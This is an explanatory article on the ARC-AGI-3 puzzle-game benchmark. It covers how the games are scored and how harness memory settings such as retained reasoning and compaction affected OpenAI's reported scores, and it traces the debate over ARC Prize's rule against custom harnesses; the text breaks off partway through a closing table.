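# ARC Prize's ruling on API settings and custom harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

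## What ARC-AGI-3 measures and how a model takes the test

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation uses to test AI systems. On 29 July 2026, the AI company OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that switching on two options in its programming interface had raised the score of its model GPT-5.6 Sol on the benchmark's public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. In a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who created the benchmark series, said that general-purpose options open to every customer are acceptable but software made for the benchmark is not. Testing a model always requires some software, at least to show it the task and pass on its answers, and the dispute was about how much that software may do.

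ARC Prize is a non-profit foundation that builds tests which people find easy and AI systems find hard. Chollet, who also created the machine-learning library Keras, founded it with Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier. Greg Kamradt is its president, and ARC Prize lists all three as board members. The tests concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the foundation defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By that definition, a test should measure how quickly a system learns something new, and should depend as little as possible on what the system already knows. ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025) used still pictures. The test-taker saw a few pairs of coloured grids and had to work out the rule that turned one grid of each pair into the other. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released on 25 March 2026, is the first in the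 series that the test-taker plays as a game.

### The games

A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), calls this grid a frame. The player responds with a single action (a key press, an undo or a click on a cell), and the game returns the next frame, or a short run of frames if something on the screen moves. Nothing changes between actions, so quick reflexes don't help. The player gets no instructions or stated goal, and has to work out what the keys do and what counts as winning by trial and error.

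Every game has at least six levels, and the public games have six to ten. Players must finish each level to reach the next. The first is a deliberately easy tutorial, which random key presses sometimes solve. Later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. The designers kept out letters, digits, recognisable objects and conventions such as green for "go". The games draw only on the sort of knowledge that small children have: that objects persist, that things fall, that some shapes are symmetrical and that some things pursue aims.

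Each game has a four-character code instead of a name, because a name might give away how it works. In the public game cd82, the player turns a container and dips it in paint to reproduce a pattern shown in the top left corner. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes an attempt at this game by Opus 4.7, a model from the AI company Anthropic. By its sixth step, the model had noted that one key rotated the container and another poured or dipped paint, but it never connected these observations and scored 0%.

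People do better, though their results vary by game. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) states that "Humans score 100%." The claim rests on tests in San Francisco, where about ten members of the public tried each game for the first time. ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them finished independently, so the 100% means that every game has been solved, not that a typical player would score 100%. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of the fourteen who tried bp35 did. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's gameplay logs that the average human tester would score 48%.

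The 135 games fall into three sets.

| Set | Games | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Demonstration: anyone can play these games or test a system on them |
| Semi-private | 55 | ARC Prize's own tests of commercial models |
| Fully private | 55 | The annual ARC Prize competition |

The semi-private set is only "semi" private because testing a commercial model requires ARC Prize to send the games to the servers of the company that runs it, and the company could in principle keep them. The foundation accepts that small risk for 55 games and guards the other 55 closely. Official scores for commercial models come only from the semi-private set, and the public games are easier by design. Outsiders can study gameplay only on the public games because ARC Prize releases only overall scores for the two hidden sets, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* notes.

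### The score

ARC Prize scores play by Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE (pronounced "ray"), which compares the number of actions an AI needs with the number a person needed when playing the same level for the first time. Only moves in the game count as actions, so long reasoning, tool calls and retries inside the AI system don't lower the score. Long reasoning does make a run more expensive, and the leaderboard shows each score against the cost of the run.

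Call the human baseline for a level *h* and the AI's count of actions *a*. To find *h*, ARC Prize ranks everyone who finished the level by number of actions and takes the upper median, which is third place whether four people finished or five. The level score, in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, is then

level score = (*h* / *a*)², up to a maximum of 1.15

An unfinished level scores 0. The maximum keeps one lucky shortcut from swamping the rest of the game. (The formula printed in the paper applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 1.32, but the paper's text also gives 115% as the most a level can earn.)

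A game's score is a weighted average of its level scores *S*, and each level's weight is its number:

game score = (1×*S*₁ + 2×*S*₂ + … + *n*×*S*ₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*)

An AI that finishes only the first *k* of a game's *n* levels can score at most (1 + … + *k*) / (1 + … + *n*) on that game, however efficiently it plays them. The total score is the unweighted average of all the game scores.

For example, an AI might play a five-level game with a baseline of 10 actions per level, finish level 1 in 10 actions and level 2 in 20, and then get no further. Level 1 scores (10/10)² = 1 and level 2 scores (10/20)² = 0.25. The level weights add up to 15, so the game score is (1×1 + 2×0.25)/15 = 1.5/15, or 10%. The cap for two finished levels is 3/15, or 20%, so it does not affect this score. The same play would earn 1.5/21, about 7%, in a six-level game and less than 3% in a ten-level game. A model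 could therefore reach a total of 7.8% by getting through the first level or two of many games and finishing none, so that total does not mean it solved about 8% of the games.

The public game ka59 has seven levels, so its weights add up to 28. Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions, got stuck on the second and scored 2.04% for the game. That score implies a human baseline of about 28 actions for the first level, since (28/37)² is roughly 0.57, and dividing that by the total weight of 28 gives roughly 2%. ARC Prize's analysts say the model misunderstood what a click did. It could still finish the first level despite that mistake, but not the second.

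Because the ratio is squared, an AI that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets a quarter of the credit for the level, and one that takes three times as many gets a ninth. At five times the baseline, the credit falls to 4% and ARC Prize stops the run to save money. A model stopped on level 2 of a five-level game also forfeits levels 3, 4 and 5, which carry 12/15 of the weight. If a model loses track of what it has already tried, each experiment it repeats lowers its score for the level and brings it closer to the cut-off.

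The rules were a little harsher at launch, when the baseline was the second-best human player and no level could earn more than 100%. ARC Prize switched to the median and the 115% maximum in April 2026, because one unusually lucky human run could set a baseline that nobody else could match. It estimated that the change affected scores by about half a percentage point.

### One turn of play

The model is the trained network, which takes in text and produces text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their leading models on their own servers, and other people's programs reach them through an API (application programming interface), a paid connection that takes in text and returns the model's reply. API settings are options the provider offers on this connection, such as how much effort the model should put into reasoning, and any paying developer can use them.

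None of this plays a game. For that the model needs a harness, the software around it that shows it the task, carries its replies back and determines what it remembers between steps. ARC Prize opens every test with the same few sentences, which tell the model that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win and that it should reply with "the exact action you want to take". One turn then goes like this:

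1. The harness takes the current frame from the game and writes it out as text, a long block of symbols with one entry per cell. It also tells the model which level it is on.
2. It sends this text through the API, together with whatever it has kept of the earlier turns.
3. The model reasons. It produces working text, which providers largely keep private, and then a reply for the harness to read.
4. The harness looks for an action in the reply. In the interface that ARC Prize documents, the keys are ACTION1 to ACTION5, the undo is ACTION7, and a click is ACTION6 with two coordinates from 0 to 63. The open-source harness in ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* accepts either free text that names an available action or a structured reply with exactly one action in it.
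5. The harness passes the action to the game, which returns the next frame. The AI's count goes up by one.

A game can take hundreds of turns, and the text accumulates. Models process text as tokens, short pieces that may be a word, part of a word or a single character. The context window is the amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can take into account at one time. One frame has 4,096 cells, and OpenAI reports that its models split the grids into about one token per character, so a frame takes at least about 4,000 tokens. The sixth level of the public game vc33 takes a person about 50 actions. An AI that matched this and kept every frame would collect more than 200,000 tokens on that level, but OpenAI's own test limited the whole conversation to 175,000.

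The foundation knew about this problem from the start. Keeping a simple running record of the frames "quickly exhausts a model's context budget", according to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper. Any harness for these games therefore has to leave something out, and the information available to a model on its sixtieth move depends on what the harness has left out by then. Both settings that OpenAI switched on concern what the harness leaves out.

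### Official scores from March to July 2026

ARC Prize runs the official tests itself and publishes the results on its verified leaderboard. The leaderboard showed little of note for the first three months.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Company | Official score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Google | 0.37% |
| 25 March | GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 0.26% |
| 25 March | Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 0.25% |
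| 25 March | Grok-4.20 | xAI | 0.00% |
| 1 May | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0.43% |
| 1 May | Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 0.18% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 30.2% |

The March figures come from The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, which reported them at launch under the original scoring. The April version of the foundation's paper uses the revised scoring and puts the same four models between 0.10% and 0.50%. Opus 4.6 is first in that list and Gemini second, which shows that the order meant little at such low scores. The date for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 is the day ARC Prize published its analysis. The July dates and scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which has since listed far higher scores, including 100% for GPT-6.2 on 17 November 2026.

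GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 18 times as much as GPT-5.5. In the meantime, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had reached 1.5%, according to the blogger Alberto in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Alberto called Sol's result both scandalously bad and scandalously good. Sol was the first commercial model to solve an entire game in ARC Prize's own tests, and the run cost close to $20,000. Alberto reports ARC Prize's diagnosis that Sol nearly always worked out a game's basic mechanics and, when it lost, failed later in planning and carrying out the plan. Alberto thought this had more to do with memory and planning than with intelligence, and expected further gains to come from the software around the model.

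Sol held the record for fifteen days, until Claude Opus 5 nearly quadrupled it and finished five public games that no model had beaten before. ARC Prize had little time for the test, so it ran the model only at its "High" reasoning setting, not "Max", according to *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

OpenAI published its post five days later. The company wrote that Sol's 7.8% score had puzzled it from the beginning, since the same model had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. Its staff reviewed some of Sol's attempts at the ARC-AGI-3 games and traced much of the trouble to the harness.

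## How the official harness handled memory, and what OpenAI changed

OpenAI's API guide describes requests as "independent and stateless", which means that the model works only from its training and the text sent with each request. ARC Prize's official harness sent the current frame, along with only the most recent of the earlier frames and the model's own replies.

### One turn in the official harness

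*ARC-AGI-3* prints in full the prompt that opens every test. The prompt ends with the sentence "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn," which is the only information the model is given about its memory.

A model might compare the last two frames, guess at a rule and plan several moves ahead in its private reasoning, but its visible reply can be as short as the name of a key. The official harness carried the reply forward and discarded the reasoning. OpenAI reports that Sol therefore had to work out the game again on every move, with only a record of its past moves and some brief notes.

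Suppose that on move 12 a model reasons that the third key rotates a container, that the container has to face the target, and that three more presses will do it. If it then replies "ACTION3", the harness keeps only that word of its output. On move 13 the model can see that it pressed the third key, and it can tell from the frames that something turned. But it no longer has the plan, so it has to work it out again or make a new one. It would still have the plan if it had included it in its reply.

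So models could keep notes under this harness, but they had to do it themselves, and the prompt didn't warn them that their reasoning would disappear. Some models write very good notes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a later model that used its own dense shorthand. One of its notes reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which gives the time and the player's position, what it is carrying and which way it faces.

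The harness did save the model's reasoning for people to study. According to ARC Prize's documentation, it sends output and reasoning to the foundation's server with each action, trimmed to fit within 16 KB, and keeps the full responses in recordings on the tester's own machine. The reasoning available to save depended on the provider. GPT-5.5 returned none in ARC Prize's default tests, so the analysts used a separate "analysis mode" run, which prompted the model to describe its thinking. The official score did not come from that run.

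### What fits in 175,000 characters

The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, a method called rolling truncation. That figure comes from OpenAI, and ARC Prize's documentation doesn't give one. *When the harness decides success* (2026), an October paper on what AI agents lose when their context fills up, reports that the current version, which ARC Prize now calls the Standard harness, works the same way. That version keeps a plain-text history of frames and visible replies, without the reasoning, and drops the oldest turns when the context is full.

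The number of frames that fit depends on how the harness writes them out. If it uses one character for each of a frame's 4,096 cells, the limit allows 175,000 / 4,096, or about 42.7 frames.

| Layout of a frame | Characters per frame | Frames that fit |
|---|---|---|
| One character per cell and nothing else | 4,096 | 42 |
| The same, with a line break after each row | 4,160 | 42 |
| The same, with a comma or space between cells as well | 8,192 | 21 |

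These are upper limits, because the model's replies take up room too. In the second layout, 42 frames leave 280 characters for all the replies. If an action triggers an animation and the harness keeps four frames from it, that action takes as much room as four ordinary ones.

The sixth level of vc33, for example, takes a person about 50 actions. A model that does as well has received 50 frames when it chooses its 50th action, one showing the starting position and 49 showing the results of its moves. If 42 frames fit, the model can no longer see the first eight or any frame from the five earlier levels. If only 21 fit, it can no longer see the first 29 frames of the current level. A model that came close to ARC Prize's cut-off, about 250 actions on this level, could see at most about the last sixth of its attempt.

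The model's notes disappeared along with the frames, because each note lasted only as long as the message that contained it. To keep a rule it had worked out on level 1, the model had to copy the rule into a new reply about every forty moves. The harness deleted messages from the early levels first, although the later levels build on them.

*When the harness decides success* starts from the hypothesis that truncation makes an agent fail only when it can't observe the lost fact again, and otherwise just makes it do extra work. Many facts in these games are easy to observe again. For example, a model that no longer knows what a key does can press it. On ARC-AGI-3, however, the extra actions lower the score. A model that would have matched a baseline of 50 actions but takes ten more to repeat tests gets (50/60)², or about 69%, of the credit for the level.

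It is hard to tell from ARC Prize's replays how many failures came from lost memory. In the public game ar25, Opus 4.7 understood by its fourth step that the pieces moved as mirror images of each other, and it finished the first level. At step 227, on the second level, it discovered that the axis of the mirror could move too, but then it began inventing rules about punching holes. The harness had room for 42 frames, so by then it would have deleted everything before about step 185. ARC Prize's analysts attributed the failure to the model's understanding and did not test whether a longer memory would have helped. Truncation did not cause the failure in cd82, the paint-dipping game, because the observations that Opus 4.7 failed to connect were only two steps apart, well before the conversation could have reached the limit. The loss of its reasoning between those steps may have contributed.

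### Retained reasoning

OpenAI's first change was to keep the private reasoning in the conversation. It rebuilt the ARC-AGI-3 harness on its Responses API, which it recommends over an older interface called Chat Completions. Each response has an ID, which the harness sends with the new frame in its next request. OpenAI's servers then reattach the earlier conversation, including the reasoning, which the harness itself never handles.

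Another option, `reasoning.context`, controls how much of the earlier reasoning goes back to the model. One value restricts it to the current turn, and another includes all earlier turns. GPT-5.6 models include all turns by default, according to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models. Sol still lost its reasoning in the official harness because the default works only if the request gives access to the earlier responses, either through an ID or by including every item from them. If a harness sends back only the text of the visible replies, there is no earlier reasoning for the option to include.

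OpenAI's models gained this ability with the GPT-5.6 family, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*. Older OpenAI models could reuse reasoning within a single turn, for instance after calling a tool, but not in later turns. ARC Prize released its benchmark in March, before OpenAI's models had this ability, so it can't have rejected the option for them when it designed the harness.

Other companies, including Google and Anthropic, offer similar ways to keep a model's reasoning between turns. *DiG-bench* (August 2026), a benchmark that also tests discovery in games, uses each provider's own mechanism in its basic harness where there is one. The stated aim is to give every model the best chance of performing well. The harness still deletes the oldest steps in very long games, but only when the model's context window is full. It never had to do so for Opus 5, which had a window of a million tokens.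 A benchmark can therefore keep reasoning between turns and still truncate long games.

The method with IDs relies on OpenAI storing the responses, which it does for 30 days by default. That would be a problem for the hidden games, because ARC Prize requires the companies it tests to agree not to retain any data. For such cases, OpenAI's API can return the reasoning in encrypted form, and the harness saves it and sends it back with the next request. This has the same effect, although the harness can't read the reasoning.

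Nobody outside OpenAI can read the raw reasoning by either route, though developers can see how many tokens it used and request a summary. The reasoning still takes up space in the context window, from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per response. A conversation that retains it therefore fills up sooner, which makes the handling of the context limit more important.

### Compaction

OpenAI's second change was to replace rolling truncation with compaction, which condenses a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. OpenAI's guide describes the process roughly as follows:

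1. The developer switches compaction on and sets a threshold in tokens. The example in the guide uses 200,000.
2. The conversation grows as usual until it crosses the threshold.
3. OpenAI's server then produces a "compaction item", which carries the important facts and reasoning forward in fewer tokens.
4. The server removes older material from the context, and the model continues from the condensed version.
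5. If the conversation grows past the threshold again, the server repeats the process.

On a long level of an ARC-AGI-3 game, compaction would remove the frame-by-frame record of the first moves, but the condensed version could still include what the model had learned from them. That depends on how well compaction works, which an outsider can't check directly because the compaction item is encrypted. OpenAI calls the item "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". A tester can see when compaction happened and how the model played afterwards, but not whether the item contained a correct rule, a mistaken one or a map of the level.

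This feature is older than GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *Compaction*, an earlier version of the guide, has examples with GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. ARC Prize tested GPT-5.4, among other models, at launch.

The two set-ups compare as follows.

| | ARC Prize's official harness, July 2026 | OpenAI's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Visible replies | Kept until truncated | Kept until compacted |
| Private reasoning | Discarded after each action | Kept until compacted |
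| Limit on the conversation | 175,000 characters | 175,000 tokens |
| Beyond the limit | Oldest messages deleted | Conversation condensed |
| What a tester can read of the model's memory | All of it | Frames and replies, but not the reasoning or the compaction item |

The last row describes a drawback of OpenAI's version for anyone who studies how models fail. In the official harness, the full log shows exactly which earlier frames and notes were in the model's context on any move. With the two settings on, part of that record is unreadable.

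### OpenAI's experiment

OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum reasoning effort on the 25 public games. With both settings on, its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

Each game makes up 4 percentage points of the total, so the extra 25 points are equivalent to Sol going from zero to a perfect score on just over six games. OpenAI illustrates the gain with a video of one six-level game. No leading model on ARC Prize's leaderboard for this game had finished any level beyond the first, and Sol finished all six with the new harness. A model that finishes only the first of six levels can earn at most 1/21 of the game's score, or just under 5%, while one that finishes all six can earn 100%, so a single game like this can raise the total by almost 4 points. OpenAI chose the game as an illustration, so it doesn't show what happened in a typical one.

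OpenAI noticed that once the model could use its earlier reasoning, it spent less time thinking before each move, because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. It also got better at learning over time and following a consistent strategy. Compaction then helped it retain what it had learned in longer runs. A smaller benefit, according to OpenAI, is that compaction frees up space in the context window. With rolling truncation, the window stays nearly full for the rest of the game once truncation begins, which can slightly impair a model's performance.

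The drop in output tokens fits this account. OpenAI counts private reasoning as output, so a model that works out the same rules again on every move uses more output tokens. The run did not necessarily cost a sixth as much, because when a harness continues a conversation by ID, OpenAI bills all the earlier input again with each request, with a discount for cached text. OpenAI did not publish the cost of either run.

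OpenAI also didn't publish the separate effect of each setting. It describes adding retained reasoning first and compaction second, but gives a score only for the two together. One of them may account for most of the gain. *When the harness decides success* points out this gap and tests the components separately, but it uses a Google model and a single run per configuration and game, so its results can't show how much each setting contributed to Sol's 25 points.

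The number of runs is also missing. A model can play the same game differently on a second attempt, and one full game won or lost moves the total by 4 points. ARC Prize also scores models on a single run, so this is normal for the benchmark, but it makes "tripled" only a rough figure. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a 25-point gap, which would take a swing of about six full games.

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang et al., 2026) had reported a score of 13.33% for Sol on the public set earlier in July. OpenAI's baseline score matches this, which suggests that OpenAI reused the existing result instead of running the official harness itself, and ran only the new version.

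The length limits also differed slightly, since OpenAI set its own at 175,000 tokens instead of 175,000 characters. OpenAI considers the difference small because the text is mostly grids, where one token is about one character. In ordinary prose a token can be a whole word, so OpenAI's limit left more room for notes, though the retained reasoning also had to fit within it. These differences seem too minor to account for much of the gain, but they mean the experiment changed slightly more than two settings.

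OpenAI attributes the result to how it trains its models. They learn to reason privately before they reply or call a tool, their reasoning stays in the conversation, and a summary replaces the conversation when it gets too long. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, work the same way. A model trained this way is unlikely to copy its reasoning into its visible replies, which would explain why Sol did so badly when the replies were all it had. Outsiders can't inspect the training, but the API guides confirm that GPT-5.6 retains reasoning by default.

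OpenAI added that it had previously traced a surprisingly low score on a public benchmark to a generic harness that dropped the model's reasoning. It recommended that anyone comparing models rely on tests that use both settings, since these best match how people use the models in its products. ARC Prize had chosen a generic harness to make comparisons between companies fairer and the models' weaknesses easier to see.

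## The rule before July 2026: no harness on the official leaderboard

ARC Prize set the rule for official scores when it launched the benchmark in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* states that the official leaderboard "will not use a harness". Every model gets the same opening prompt, and ARC Prize supplies no tools, such as one for running code. The leaderboard is for models that are "served behind a general-purpose API" and not specially prepared for the games.

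In practice, "no harness" meant that ARC Prize would use only its own minimal harness to test every model. The phrase can't be literally true, since every test needs some software.

ARC Prize's testing policy, as forum users quoted it in late March, allowed only generic, minimal prompts. It ruled out hand-crafted tools, "tailored model configuration" and client-side harnesses, which run on the tester's side of the API rather than on the provider's servers.

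### Why ARC Prize barred harnesses

ARC Prize defines general intelligence as the ability to deal with problems that a system was not designed or trained for. If engineers study the games and write software that helps a model play them, the score partly measures the engineers. ARC Prize wanted to test models the way it tests members of the public who walk into its testing centre for the first time, with no strategy briefing and no external tools. It gives a similar reason in its current policy, which aims to use the same procedure for all test-takers so that nobody benefits from extra information.

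The paper calls this developer-aware generalisation, a term from Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. It means coping with situations that neither the system nor its developers have met before. A harness can break that condition even if the model has never seen the games, because the person who wrote the harness has seen them.

The foundation also had a recent reason to worry about preparation. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the prompt showed the coloured grids as numbers and didn't mention the benchmark or say which colour each number stood for. The model's reasoning still included the phrase "Target is Green (3)", and 3 is green in ARC's colour scheme. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the model had trained on a lot of ARC data. It believes that leading models had in effect been trained for both earlier benchmarks, whether or not their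 makers intended it.

### Two kinds of overfitting

A system overfits when it learns details specific to its training or test material instead of something that carries over to new cases. ARC Prize wanted to keep two forms of overfitting off the official leaderboard.

Task-specific overfitting means preparing for particular games and then being tested on them. ARC Prize built an extreme example itself, an open-source harness that scores 100% on the public set by replaying recorded human games. Few developers would submit something so blatant, but a harness can include less of the same kind of knowledge, such as a hint about what a certain shape does. ARC Prize can't check whether a developer looked at the public games, so it never reports public-set scores on the official leaderboard.

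Domain-specific overfitting means preparing for ARC-AGI-3 games in general. A company might train a model on thousands of generated lookalikes, or a developer might write a harness with strategies that suit this type of game. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness of the second kind, called WorldModeler. Its prompt of about 600 lines tells the model to write a simulator of the game in Python and keep it up to date. It also includes helper scripts and subagents, which are extra copies of the model that take on side tasks such as analysing animations. None of this gives away the answer to any one game, but it would be of little use for other tasks, such as drafting a contract.

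Hidden games protect a benchmark much better against task-specific overfitting than against domain-specific overfitting. A replay of the public games is useless on the hidden ones, but a good general strategy for ARC-AGI-3 would work on both. ARC Prize made the hidden games different from the public ones to make such a strategy harder to transfer, but they still share the same grid, the same few actions and the same progression through levels. The foundation therefore restricted harnesses as well as hiding the games.

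ARC Prize interpreted domain-specific preparation broadly. Its examples included human instructions in a harness and even "hand-crafting harness configuration choices such as which tools to use".

### The Duke harness on two games

To support the rule, ARC Prize cited an experiment from before the launch, in which it hired researchers to build harnesses around the three games it had published as a preview. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes these games. In ls20, the player carries a symbol across a map and must transform it to match another object. In ft09, the player completes a pattern, and in vc33, the player shifts volumes between objects until they reach the right heights.

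A team at Duke University built one of the harnesses. To handle long histories, the harness let the model write Python code to find what it needed in its record of past moves. With this help, the model finished all three games in about as many actions as people take.

ARC Prize then tested the harnesses on the whole public set, which the researchers could not see while building the harnesses. It reports "extreme bimodal performance", meaning that scores tended to be either very high or very low, and gives two examples, both with Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

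| Game | No added harness | Duke harness |
|---|---|---|
| A variant of tr87 | 0.0% | 97.1% |
| bp35 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

ARC Prize concluded that the text format of the frames can't be what holds models back, since Opus 4.6 got a nearly perfect score on a game in that format. It also concluded that purpose-built harnesses are a poor measure of progress, because good results on games their builders have seen don't carry over to other games.

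The first result shows that Opus 4.6 could win a game on which it otherwise scored nothing, once software provided something it lacked. But the Duke harness also let the model run code on the frames, and it may have used code to find its way around the grid. If so, the result doesn't show that the model could read the grid unaided.

The second conclusion doesn't follow from these two games. Neither tr87 nor bp35 was among the three games the researchers worked with, although The Decoder described tr87, the 97.1% game, as a known one. The harness therefore succeeded on one unfamiliar game and failed on another. If anything, the tr87 result is evidence that a harness can carry over to a new game.

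Results on the full set are more informative. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists the Read-Grep-Bash Agent, by the same four Duke researchers, at 50.2% on the 25 public games. Even if that included perfect scores on the three preview games, the average on the other 22 would be about 43%. The entry is dated 13 March, before the launch. If this is the harness that ARC Prize tested, much of its benefit did carry over to games its builders hadn't seen.

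The Duke team's later work suggests why the benefit was uneven. Its next harness, PRO-LONG, saves every frame, action and outcome in a log file that the model can search with code. Fox and colleagues found that the log helped most clearly in games where the current frame doesn't contain enough information to work out the rules. In the public game g50t, for example, a player who rewinds leaves behind a "ghost" that repeats the player's earlier path, so it helps to know exactly what that path was. A searchable history is less useful in games where everything important is visible at once.

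With PRO-LONG, Opus 4.6 averaged 42.4% on the public set over two runs. Without the log, PRO-LONG is a standard coding agent (a model that can read and write files and run commands). That version scored between 15.7 and 21 percentage points lower across the three models compared, so Opus 4.6 scored above 21% even without the log. Scores also varied widely between runs of the same model, which is another reason not to put much weight on two scores from two games.

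At least one harness design has improved performance outside ARC-AGI-3, contrary to the foundation's argument that ARC-AGI-3 harnesses can raise scores "without improving performance on any other domain". Fox and colleagues found that adding the log multiplied a coding agent's scores by up to 2.2 on NetHack, an old computer game about exploring a dungeon. Because NetHack is also a game, this result doesn't show that the method would help with office work.

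These findings weaken ARC Prize's evidence more than they weaken its rule. A searchable log is still something a person chose to add after thinking about long games, and the official leaderboard was supposed to show what models do without such help.

### A separate leaderboard for harnesses

ARC Prize wrote that better harnesses let AI automate more tasks, which is economically valuable even if it isn't progress towards AGI. It expected ARC-AGI-3 to prompt a lot of harness research in 2026, and therefore set up the community leaderboard, where anyone can submit a system. Developers mostly report their own scores, and ARC Prize doesn't verify them by default. It warns readers not to take the scores as evidence of progress towards AGI. On GitHub, it calls the list a showcase of methods and "not a ranking".

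The paper presents the community leaderboard as a place for domain-specific harnesses, but by May the site required submissions to be "general purpose and reproducible", according to the text quoted in *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard*. ARC Prize's own entries included a "Human Intelligence Harness" that scored 95.3% on the public games. Its description, "Maximum human intelligence built into an agent harness", is the opposite of general purpose. ARC Prize presumably meant it as a warning about how little a high public score can mean.

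Another of ARC Prize's entries came closer to testing general tools. In May, the foundation adapted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to play the games with memory and code execution. The agent scored 5.2% on the public set, far below the Duke entry, at a cost of $2,912. This suggests that memory and code tools don't guarantee a good result. Much depends on how someone sets them up, which is why ARC Prize treated the set-up as a human contribution.

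The ban also didn't apply to ARC Prize's annual competition, in which entrants' open-source systems compete on hidden games. ARC Prize awarded its first milestone prize, worth $37,500, for the best entries up to the end of June. First place went to "The Duck", by Tufa Labs, which uses a small open-source model that plays by writing and running Python. ARC Prize compared The Duck to the Duke harness.

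### Objections in spring 2026

The rule met resistance within days. Symbolica AI announced that its harness, Arcgentica, had raised Opus 4.6's score on the public set from almost nothing to 36%. Arcgentica has a main agent that never interacts with the game directly and delegates to four others, which explore, form theories, test them and carry out solutions. In *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, the forum user lairv pointed out that a score with a harness didn't qualify for the official leaderboard, and added that Symbolica's developers said the harness wasn't specific to the benchmark. Chollet wrote in the same discussion that the harness was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific", and linked to its prompts as proof.

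A former contributor to Symbolica's underlying software, posting as cxdorn, argued by contrast that the software itself was general, but that any agent needs a description of the application it works with and advice on how to use its tools. In that sense, every harness is partly specific to its task. Chollet objected to how much the prompts explained, but neither he nor the paper specified how much explanation would be acceptable.

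Other critics objected to the ban on tools. One compared it to testing a mechanic's skill while forbidding wrenches. Another user replied that a closer comparison would be forbidding only tools that someone else had made for that particular job. This user was defending a narrower rule than ARC Prize's, since ARC Prize withheld ordinary tools too.

In a forum discussion of the launch, Chollet argued that a true AGI wouldn't need people to adapt it to a new task, because it could build its own harness and choose its own tools if it needed them. According to The Decoder, he made a similar argument on X, saying that either AGI is possible and will eventually solve the games because ordinary people can, or AI is an automation tool that will always need human help with each new task.

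This is a good argument against writing strategies for a model, but a weaker one against giving it a workspace. In ARC Prize's harness, a model could only produce text, so it could write a program but not run it. It also lost its private plan after every action, whereas a human player remembers the plan behind the previous move without doing anything special. One forum user doubted that a model with such limited memory could specialise itself for a new game. Chollet's two positions leave out the possibility that a model could learn a game by itself if it were allowed to remember its own reasoning.

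The dispute over eyesight was similar. Human testers saw a coloured picture while models received a long block of symbols, so one commenter called eyesight a harness that only people got to use. Someone from ARC Prize's side jokingly proposed making the test fair by admitting only robots that could come to the testing centre and use a keyboard, mouse and screen. The paper answers more seriously with the 97.1% result on tr87, but this shows at most that a model that can also run code can work with the text format. ARC Prize had no human results with that format for comparison.

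Another objection was that the hidden games made the rule unnecessary. In the same forum thread, then titled *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, the user falcor84 argued that harnesses that overfit should simply lose points on the hidden test. ARC Prize had done roughly this in its 2025 preview competition, where it tested eight entries on three hidden games and the winner scored 12.58%. A hidden test would expose a harness full of facts about the public games, but not one that encodes good advice for ARC-AGI-3 games in general. The foundation didn't want to credit a model for that advice either, so falcor84's proposal addresses only part of its concern, though hidden test scores would have shown how much the general advice helped.

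### What the rule left open

ARC Prize could control what it added to a model, but it could not know what a provider had already added. It acknowledged in the paper that models got no tools from the tester but might use their own behind the API, which it called a black box. One forum user asked why a Python interpreter was forbidden in a harness while the same interpreter was acceptable behind the API.

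ARC Prize accepted what lay behind the API because a company that sells a model to millions of people for every kind of task has little to gain from building in tools that work only for puzzle games. The foundation predicted that the best harness ideas would move behind the API if they were general enough. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason in steps before it answers. According to the paper, this began as an outside technique applied to OpenAI's GPT-3, then became an internal project at OpenAI and finally a product, the reasoning model o1.

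But a provider can adopt an idea without making it automatic. Retained reasoning and compaction run on OpenAI's servers, but ARC Prize's harness would have had to request them. The paper covers both software built by the tester and processes that the provider runs unseen. It doesn't mention features that the provider builds and the tester switches on.

The spring wording points in different directions when applied to such features.

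| Wording | What it suggests about the two settings |
|---|---|
| No client-side harness | Allowed, since OpenAI's servers do most of the work |
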